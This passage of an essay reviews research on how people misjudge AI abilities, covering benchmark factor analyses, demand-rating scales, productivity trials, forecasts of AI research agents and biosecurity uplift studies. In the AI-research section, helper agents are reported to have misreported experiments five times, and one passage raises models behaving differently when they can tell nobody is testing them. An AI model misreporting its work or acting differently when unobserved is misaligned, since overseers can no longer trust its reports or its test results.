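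A larger analysis in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found one dominant factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. According to Krakauer, the figure for people is typically 40 to 60 percent.

These percentages describe about the same amount of agreement as Epoch's correlation of 0.73. If K tests all correlate with each other at r, the first component accounts for (1 + (K − 1)r) / K of the variation. For five tests with a correlation of 0.71, that is 77 percent. Epoch's first component accounted for only about half of the variation, perhaps because its benchmarks were more varied and included tests of vision and computer use.

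### High correlations with unfamiliar patterns of difficulty

Even a perfect correlation between two tests does not show which one models will do worse on. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 percent at counting letters, and 60, 80 and 100 percent on a law exam. The correlation is 1, so anyone who knows how the scores are related can work out a model's letter-counting score from its law score. But every model does worse at counting letters, which people find far easier than law. An overseer who judged by human difficulty, and knew only that a model scored 80 percent on the law exam, would expect it to count letters almost perfectly, when it actually scores 60 percent. AI performance can therefore be jagged and still have a strong general factor.

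Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people: completing an abstract pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Each test came in several versions, some harder than others and some with pictures instead of text. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the pattern of which versions were harder matched the human pattern about as well as one person's matched another's. For the other eight models, it was unrelated to the human pattern or tended to be the reverse of it. The human comparison group was small, with 11 people on two of the tests.

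In the box search, people mainly struggled to remember which boxes they had already opened. The researchers gave the models a full record of earlier moves, yet several still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score on a picture version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the same boxes. Performance on the pattern puzzles in picture form was almost unrelated to the models' average on standard benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09), although a combined score for all three tests correlated with that average at 0.86. These correlations are rough because there were so few models, but they show how a test can be largely independent of the general factor.

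### Rating what each task demands

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) developed a method for predicting whether a model will succeed at a particular task, which correlations between benchmarks cannot do. The method, called ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), replaces a single scale of difficulty with separate scales for the different things that can make a task hard. Lexin Zhou also led the 2024 study that compared human difficulty with the errors of 32 models.

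There are 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding what other people think, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves, which make it harder without requiring more skill. For example, a question with ten simple sums gives a model ten chances to make a mistake but requires no more mathematical ability than a question with one. A further rating records how easily someone could guess the answer.

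Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. The levels depend on how many people could meet the demand. Roughly one person in ten can answer a question at level 2, and one in a hundred can answer one at level 3. In a classic puzzle, somebody moves a marble while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where she will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

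Zhou and colleagues wrote a description of every level, with three examples each, and had GPT-4o use them to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They then gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher than the one they were measuring, so that a failure was less likely to be due to another demand. They plotted the model's success rate at each level and fitted a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, estimated from 3,785 questions.

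Repeating this for all 18 scales gives an ability profile. Larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step, even small ones, were better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. Two models could therefore have similar average scores but fail at different tasks, so one index may not be enough.

An ability profile can also explain why scores on similar-sounding benchmarks disagree. A small DeepSeek reasoning model had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on the three main reasoning scales. It was tested on four benchmarks that supposedly measure reasoning.

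| Benchmark | Accuracy | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Little reasoning |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Moderately hard reasoning |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Easier reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Very hard reasoning |

An overseer who knew only the first result would have badly overestimated the model's reasoning. Benchmark names were often misleading too. In MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, attention to detail was the demand that varied enough to separate strong models from weak ones. Several benchmarks that supposedly test data analysis or reasoning about time varied mainly in how much everyday knowledge they required. Some benchmarks with different names may therefore correlate because they partly test the same thing.

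### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. They tested these programs on new questions from tasks in the training data, then on tasks they had left out, and finally on whole benchmarks they had left out. Discrimination means the same as in the experiment on chatbots' explanations. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates.

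| Questions | Discrimination | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Predicting the model's average accuracy for every question would give a discrimination of 0.5. The researchers also trained a language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, to make the same predictions from the text of each question. It did about as well as the ratings on familiar tasks and slightly worse on new ones (0.79). A program that used only the average meaning of the words in a question scored 0.74 on new tasks. The ratings outperformed both methods by a much larger margin on new benchmarks. Ratings therefore help most when an overseer has the least relevant evidence, although their advantage on new tasks was small.

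The predictions were also better than people's judgements in earlier experiments. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues had a discrimination of about 0.6, even though they could read the models' answers. But those experiments used different questions and models, and the prediction programs could learn from thousands of earlier results, far more than an overseer has after trying a model on a few dozen tasks.

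Even 0.75 means that, given one question the model gets right and one it gets wrong, the program ranks them in the wrong order a quarter of the time. This is good enough for sending routine questions to whichever model is most likely to answer them correctly, but not for showing that a model cannot do something dangerous. The 15 models are also old now. The newest are small DeepSeek reasoning models from January 2025. Profiling today's models would require harder questions, because the battery has few at level 5 or above and the researchers already had to extrapolate to estimate some of these models' abilities above 5.

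### Working out which ability is missing

Zhou and colleagues separate one ability from another by leaving out questions that demand more of a different ability than of the one being measured. Burden and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule, which they illustrate with an agent that fails to fetch a hidden reward.

Suppose the task needs both memory and navigation, and the agent has a 0.5 probability of having each ability, independently. On any task, it succeeds with probability 0.9 if it has every ability the task needs and 0.1 if it does not. If it fails to fetch the hidden reward, the probability that it has memory falls from 0.50 to 0.36. The evaluator can then test it on a task that needs only navigation. If it passes, navigation was probably not the problem, and the probability for memory falls further, to 0.17. If it fails, poor navigation can explain the first failure too, and the probability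 for memory rises back to 0.48. A result on a task that does not involve memory can therefore change what the evaluator should believe about memory.

This approach makes good use of a few tests, but somebody has to specify which abilities each task needs and how those abilities combine. Zhou and colleagues point out that experts have had to do this by hand, which limits how many tasks they can cover. Zhou and colleagues rate tasks automatically and can cover thousands.

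### Objections to human-written scales

Statistical methods such as factor analysis can also extract the abilities behind test scores, but the results depend on which models and benchmarks the researchers include. In their supplementary material, Zhou and colleagues mention one factor analysis of language models that found three factors and another that found one. Scales written in advance, by contrast, do not change when new models appear, and people can understand them.

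But people's ideas about the mind may not fit machines. Zhou and colleagues adapted their scales partly from research on human and animal abilities, and they concede that every such list is "culture-laden". They also define the levels by the proportion of people who could answer, so the measurement still depends on what people find difficult. This objection is weaker here than for human projection, because the method does not assume that a model fails wherever people do. The prediction programs learn from each model's own results how much each demand affects it. If a model has a vast memory for facts, the program will learn that high knowledge demands barely affect its performance.

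The programs cannot learn from a feature that no scale measures. Language models read text in chunks that often contain several letters, which makes counting letters harder for them than for people. None of the 18 scales measures this difficulty, so "How many times does the letter r appear in 'strawberry'?" would probably receive low ratings on all of them, and someone using the profile would expect the model to answer correctly. An evaluator can add a scale for such a weakness only after discovering it.

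GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with those of five people, all of whom co-wrote the study. This agreement shows that a language model can apply the scales' descriptions much as people do, but not that the descriptions capture what makes tasks hard for language models. The accuracy of the predictions is better evidence for that, though it was measured only on text questions with short, checkable answers. The researchers left out tasks with lengthy or multiple valid answers and removed questions on which two automatic graders disagreed, so the results provide little evidence about long projects in which a model acts on its own.

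### Limits on prediction from behaviour

Better scales cannot remove all uncertainty about new settings, because different systems can behave identically in every test and differently elsewhere. Suppose a model completes 90 percent of programming tasks in testing, where instructions are always clear. In real use, 30 percent of tasks have vague instructions. The clear tasks contribute 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percentage points, to its overall success rate. The vague ones could contribute from 0 to 30 points, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 63 to 93 percent.

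Testing the model on another thousand tasks with clear instructions would make the 90 percent figure more precise but would not narrow this range. The evaluator can narrow it only by testing with vague instructions or by assuming something about their effect. Assuming that vague instructions never help, for example, lowers the upper limit to 90 percent. The lower limit stays at 63 percent until the evaluator has reason to think the model can complete some tasks with vague instructions. If every task in real use differs from the tests and the evaluator assumes nothing, the range is 0 to 100 percent.

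Every method in this section relies on assumptions to narrow the range. Epoch's index assumes that one number sums up a model's abilities, and ADeLe assumes that tasks with the same ratings are about equally hard for a given model. Holding back whole benchmarks is a fair check on such assumptions for tasks that resemble benchmark questions, but not for how a model behaves when it can tell that nobody is testing it, or for a week of unsupervised work in a hospital's computer network.

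## Consultants, programmers and AI researchers: whether experience corrects expectations

An overseer who works with an AI system every day sees many of its successes and failures, and could use them to correct mistaken first guesses about its abilities. Participants in the 60-round delegation experiment largely did this, but they had only two kinds of problem to learn about and found out after every choice whether the answer was right. Professionals know their own work well, but they usually get worse feedback than this on an AI system's work.

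### Consultants in 2023

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some could use GPT-4, and the others worked without AI. GPT-4 was capable of the 18 tasks in one set, which included thinking up a new shoe and planning its launch. Consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12 percent more of these tasks, worked 25 percent faster and received quality ratings about 40 percent higher.

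The researchers chose another task because they expected GPT-4 to get it wrong. The consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to work out which of a company's brands deserved investment. About 84 percent of those without AI got it right, and the rate was 19 percentage points lower among those with GPT-4.

Gans notes that AI lowered performance on work that looked similar to the work it improved. Both assignments were ordinary consulting, so a consultant who had just seen GPT-4 do well on one had little reason to distrust it on the other. Most consultants could evidently solve the second problem unaided, so professional skill did not reliably keep them from accepting a bad answer. The experiment didn't measure how often such tasks come up in real work, since the researchers deliberately chose one. It was also too short to test the effect of months of practice, and GPT-4 is long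 out of date.

### Programmers in 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers working on software they knew very well, having contributed to their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI tools, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

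The table converts the results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The measured slowdown has a wide margin of error, from 2 to 39 percent, but even a 2 percent slowdown is far from the 20 percent saving the programmers believed they had made. They misjudged AI's effect even though they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it.

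Becker and colleagues found that programmers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and that those who had used it before the study slowed down about as much as the rest.

One likely reason is that each programmer did each task only once. Someone who finishes a task in two hours with AI never finds out that it would have taken an hour and 41 minutes without it. The programmers did notice the AI's individual failures, since they accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, but nobody showed them how much time those failures took in total. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have assumed that it was therefore faster.

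These programmers misjudged how useful the AI was to them, which is not quite the same as misjudging its abilities. Their projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and much of what they knew about the code was not written down. An equally capable tool might have saved time for a newcomer or on a small new project.

### Newer tools and larger claims

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial and began a second one with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for ten programmers from the first trial and 4 percent less for 47 new ones, though both estimates are uncertain enough that a small slowdown remains possible.

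METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the programmers who expected the most from AI were the most likely not to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. A later reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a saving of about 20 percent after allowing for the missing tasks and programmers, using values deliberately chosen to favour a high figure.

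So programmers probably did work faster with AI by early 2026, though nobody knows by how much. Their growing confidence may have been justified, but because of it many of them did not take part in the experiment that could have checked it.

Self-reported gains from AI have kept rising. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. This difference makes sense if people use AI partly for things that were not worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard that a research project doesn't need.

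Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains, which may mean that people gain more from AI with practice or that enthusiasts use it more. METR examined the seven respondents who claimed the largest gains. It could see published work from two of them, and judged that both were overstating their gains.

METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR suspects, without much confidence, that the staff were thinking of how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been. The staff may instead have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less. If the first explanation is right, knowing about the programmers' measured error lowered the staff's expectations, and further practice might not have done so.

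### Twelve forecasts about AI research

AI researchers and evaluators study these systems for a living, so they should be harder to surprise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

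Twelve of the study's coauthors had predicted the outcome, knowing the agents' setup but not the research questions. Their median probability of at least a weak acceptance was 30 percent. Two people said 10 percent or less and one said 95 percent. Two rejections are compatible with the median forecast but hardly prove that it was well judged.

The forecasters also gave a median probability of 60 percent that the agents would not produce an acceptable paper but would still answer the question in a new and defensible way, or at least impress the reviewer. It is hard to say which forecasters were right, because the graders found a few minor results interesting and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but the agents made little progress on the questions.

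Seven of the twelve forecasters expected any failure to come mainly from a lack of creativity and judgement, and the graders' complaints supported this. The forecasters were less accurate about some details. One of them skipped the question about specific events, so most rows in the table are out of eleven.

| Expected problem | Forecasters who expected it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 | Both agents rejected good ideas after small, weak tests |
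| Getting stuck on errors it could not resolve | 9 of 11 | The agents resolved every technical obstacle but one |
| Selective reporting of results | 7 of 11 | The researchers found no evidence of it |
| Obvious formatting mistakes | 7 of 11 | Both papers broke the page limit |
| Misreporting an experiment | 4 of 11 | Helper agents did so five times, and the main agent caught it each time |

The forecasters' clearest error was to underestimate the agents' engineering ability. The agents repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only obstacle people had to remove was a bug in the software connecting the agent to its tools. Most of the forecasters had recently co-written a study in which a similar agent built and released an iPhone app on its own. They had seen strong evidence of this kind of ability, but still expected too little of the agents when the setting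 changed from app development to research. They also expected more dishonesty than the researchers found. The agents tended to start with attractive claims but drop them when the results were poor.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. Two of the forecasters had co-written one of the original papers and helped to review the agent's version of it. The results describe what particular agents did in mid-2026. A further run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed many of the same weaknesses, but Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time and planned to repeat the experiment with newer models.

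### Feedback from the wrong places

A user can get plenty of feedback and still not know where a system is reliable. Gans explains this by placing tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. At some points on the line, the system knows the right answer. Between them it has to estimate from the nearest known point on each side. The expected squared error of its answer is

error = (distance to left point × distance to right point) / distance between the two points

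The error is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two neighboring known points. An answer is worth 1 − error/q to the user, where q is the error at which an answer becomes worthless. The smaller q is, the more a given error reduces the answer's value. Not using the system is worth 0. Users see how the system did on the tasks they have checked, but not where the known points are.

On the bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, the average error is 1.13 if q is 1. A user who has to rely on the system everywhere or nowhere would lose 0.13 per task by relying on it, so they should refuse, and they gain nothing. A user who could see the error at every point would use the same system on all of each short span and on the first and last 1.17 metres of each long one. That is 43 percent of all tasks, and the average gain over all tasks, including those the user does without it,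 is 0.24.

Real users are somewhere in between. They check some answers and generalise to tasks that seem similar. This works fairly well in a narrow job where tasks vary in only a few ways, but it gets much harder as tasks vary in more ways. Suppose reliability depends on a document's length, subject and format, and there are five kinds of each. If users can't infer anything about one combination from success with another, they have 125 combinations to check. With five such features, there are 3,125.

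Gans derives what he calls a speed limit on this kind of learning, though the name is a little misleading. His theorem puts an upper bound on how much uncertainty remains after a given number of checks, so it guarantees a minimum rate of learning rather than a maximum. The guarantee applies only to users who always test the system where they are least sure of it. Few people with real work to finish will do that, because it means giving the system tasks that they think may go wrong.

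Workers may also skip checking to save effort. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, describe workers who have no mistaken beliefs and still delegate more than their employer would like. In one example, the worker gets a task right 75 percent of the time and the AI system 65 percent. A worker who finds the task tiresome enough will still hand it over unchecked, even though this makes failure more likely. Heavy reliance on an AI system is therefore weak evidence that people overrate it. A worker who never checks the system's work will also not learn much about where it fails.

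### Probing an AI partner

Some people set small tests for a system while they work with it. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) paired 21 members of a chess club with an AI teammate. On each turn, one partner chose the type of piece to move and the other chose the move. The human decided who took which role. The AI played at the level of an intermediate club player and was designed to make humanlike mistakes. The players did not know how strong it was.

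In interviews afterwards, some players said they had used turns with an obvious move to test how good their partner was. One let the AI choose the piece when the opponent was threatening to take one for free, to see whether it would notice. Such a test carries little risk when the player still makes the final move, because the player already knows the answer and loses little if the AI gets it wrong. But the item response model implies that easy tests can show that a partner is weak without revealing much about how strong it is.

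The other players mostly learned from events in the game as they came up, and often drew strong conclusions from very little evidence. One traced a whole defensive strategy to a single early move that lost a knight. Another thought the AI was getting "worse and worse" and playing badly on purpose, although its strength setting never changed. Others came to trust the same AI more as the game went on. Nargund and colleagues did not count the probes or test whether players who used them judged the AI more accurately, so we don't know how well probing works.

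### When a new model arrives

What a user learns about one model may be wrong about the next. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in METR's first trial could believe that AI had slowed the work down a few months earlier, but found it much harder to believe that newer models would, since they needed far less guidance. The participant warned that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

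Cautious users can miss such improvements. In Gans's model, a user who has learned to avoid a task doesn't give it to the new version either, and so never finds out that the new version can do it. Dreyfuss and Raux's manager who never tries the AI system is in the same position. If people learn from experience only about similar tasks, they may never notice an improvement on tasks unlike those they use the system for. Improvements close to their usual work are easier to discover, because a surprisingly good answer there also raises their expectations for neighbouring tasks.

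Gans assumes that an update never makes a system worse at anything, so trying the new version carries no added risk. He shows that users can still miss improvements because they remain cautious after using the old version. If updates can make a system worse at some tasks, trust in the old version can be just as misleading, and a user may keep handing over a task that the new version does badly.

Users can also expect too much of an upgrade. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) use a mathematical model of workers who decide how much effort to put into each project alongside an AI system. Workers who judge the system correctly get more done as it improves. Those who overrate it cut back their own effort too far, and over a certain range a better system leads to worse joint results. Those who underrate it still gain from each improvement, but more slowly. The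 model does not show how common either mistake is in real workplaces.

An overseer can guard against some of this by recording the tasks that an old version failed, along with some that it passed, and rerunning them all on each new release. The record won't help with tasks that nobody tried on the old version.

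## Biosecurity experts: test scores underestimated, laboratory help overestimated

The programmers in the trials above judged how much AI helped with their own work, but biosecurity experts have to judge how much it would help somebody else, often an imagined attacker with little training. This help is called uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. Measuring uplift takes months and many volunteers, so overseers often infer it from the system's own test scores. Two surveys asked experts and skilled forecasters for predictions, one about test scores and the other about uplift. In the first, most respondents thought AI would not match a top team on a virology test until after 2030, but it did so within months. In the second, respondents expected AI to help novices in a laboratory much more than it did.

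### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Each question includes a list of statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing on five statements would succeed 3 percent of the time. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialities. In April 2025 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 44 percent, and METR (2026) notes that it outperformed 94 percent of the experts.

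In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 78 percent of the experts had a doctorate, and 27 of the 46 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The median respondent expected AI to reach the threshold after 2030, but the researchers found that o3 had already reached it.

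The survey also shows how much the experts inferred from such a score. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3 percent for 2028. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI had matched the top team on the test, and to 1.25 percent if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It is odd that the test result raised the estimate more, because a score is only indirect evidence that a model could give such help. A model that good might also be useful to trained biologists, which could justify some of the concern. But the experts seem to have treated a high score as roughly equivalent to real help.

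### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured that help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, in versions without the usual filters for dangerous questions.

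All participants had safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but nobody taught them laboratory work. They received a goal for each task and had to work out the method and materials themselves. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Three of the five tasks were the core of the trial. They were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. Together they were a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they left out some of an attacker's problems, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The figures below come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

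| Task | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

Only five of the 76 people without models and four of the 77 with models completed all three core tasks. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, although the difference for growing cells is close. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, that difference was significant (80 percent with models against 63 percent without).

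The models did seem to help people get further. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. That group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

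### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 skilled forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete the three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
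| Skilled forecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts, mostly because they greatly overestimated what novices could do with the internet alone. They expected AI models to add 10 percentage points, only slightly more than the 8 points the skilled forecasters expected.

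Virologists may overrate beginners because the beginners they see are usually learning under supervision. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques within days with supervision and within weeks without it, but need years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. The trial partly supports these estimates. More than half of the people without models learned to grow cells. The researchers had expected fewer to succeed, because beginners traditionally learn the necessary skills from a mentor.

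The ranking of the groups is uncertain because each had so few respondents. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, though the order held in more than three quarters of the simulations that Parry and colleagues ran to check it. The trial's designers were no better at predicting its results, having planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them.

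### How much help the trial can rule out

Because so few people succeeded, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If models doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the success rate would rise from 6.6 to about 12 percent. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting such an effect.

Two more successes in the group with models would also have reversed the result. About 14 people in that group produced the virus and 12 assembled the DNA, but only four did both. If six had done both, the group's success rate would have been 7.8 percent, higher than that of the group without models.

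Whether the respondents overestimated the help therefore depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Their median forecasts imply a gain of 15 percentage points. By a rough calculation from the counts, the true effect lies between a loss of 10 points and a gain of 7, so 15 was almost certainly too high. The same forecasts imply that models would make success 2.25 times as likely. Hong and colleagues put that ratio between 0.24 and 2.62, so the trial does not rule out 2.25. The virologists' forecasts imply a ratio of 1.33, almost exactly what the pooled analysis estimated for the core tasks.

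The gain in percentage points probably matters more for security, because it determines how many more people could do the work. If hardly any novices can do it alone, doubling their chances still leaves very few who can.

### Why a high score may not help a novice

Answering test questions and helping a novice are different abilities, and how much an AI system helps also depends on the novice. The expert who writes a test question has already noticed the problem, chosen the relevant details and described them in the right technical terms. A novice in a laboratory has to do all this alone, then judge whether the system's answer is wrong and carry out the steps by hand.

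Hong and colleagues found several signs of this difficulty. Forty percent of the people with access to models never uploaded a picture, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things.

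Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with models came to think that the models were helping them less, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped them. Much like the forecasters, the group without models had to imagine the help without receiving any.

A person who outscored 94 percent of virologists would be very useful working beside a beginner in the laboratory, because they could see a mistake and point it out without being asked. A chatbot has only the information the user thinks to type or photograph, so respondents who pictured the model as such a person would have expected too much of it in the trial. Human projection could also explain why respondents in the first survey underestimated test scores, because questions that most virologists get wrong seem likely to be too hard for a machine as well. But neither survey tested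 this explanation, and the two had different samples. General optimism about novices also explains part of the error in the second survey.

A model working alone can perform much better than people using it, even when the task requires no manual skill. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), language models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9 percent of test cases. Members of the public who used the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than people without the models.

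### Novices on computer-based biology tasks

Other novices benefited much more from language models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the shorter questions, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with the internet alone. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the long coding tasks, usually one each. The models were from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so newer models cannot explain the better results.

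The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with models. The researchers and a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but accuracy rose from about 5 to 17 percent, a little more than threefold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5 percent without models, hardly better than guessing, and 28 percent with them. The table compares aided novices with the models alone and with experts, who could use the internet but no models.

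| Test | Novices with models | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 28% | 22% | 44% (o3) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 31% | 41% (average model) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 33% | 49% (best model) |

The comparison with experts favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. It still shows that someone with no training in biology can reach expert scores by using a model. The comparison with models alone shows that people often made the models' answers worse. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but participants had no easy way to know when to defer. When they said they were completely certain of an answer, they scored only about 45 percent with models and 35 percent without.

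Models gave no advantage on one long task, where participants with models scored 53 percent and those without scored 58 percent. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it supplied much of the information that the models would otherwise have helped participants find. The result is hard to interpret because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

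The results of the computer-based study and the laboratory trial are compatible because a novice can score points on a test by copying a model's answer, but in a laboratory must also turn that answer into physical work. The samples also differed, as some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, which may have helped them get better answers.

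People with some training might gain more than either group of novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that basic university training in biology helps users ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people with more biology experience gained more from the models when growing cells. But nearly all their participants had very little experience, so the trial is a weak basis for estimating how much AI would help a biology graduate.

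### Wrong advice from mid-2025 models

Some of the laboratory failures began on the computer. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the participants' laboratory notebooks and chats with the models. They focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose suitable pieces of DNA and a way to join them before doing anything by hand.

Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The original analysis made manual skill look like the main obstacle because it counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

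The models often gave wrong advice, especially when questions were poorly written, and novices could not tell that the advice was bad. So the difference between knowing and doing explains only part of the gap. Models that beat most virologists on a test also failed at advising novices, a different task that required no physical work.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded as often as the 29 who did, about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. If a third of those 25 had completed all three core tasks, as four of the 12 did, the overall success rate would have been about 11 percent instead of 5. This estimate is probably too high, because people who recognised a workable plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

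After learning the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their expectations, predicting that 7 percent of novices with models would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. They may have lowered them too far, since a single trial with nine successes is weak evidence about models released years later, and respondents in the earlier survey had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve at virology questions. In November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work, so nobody yet knows whether the lower forecasts are right.

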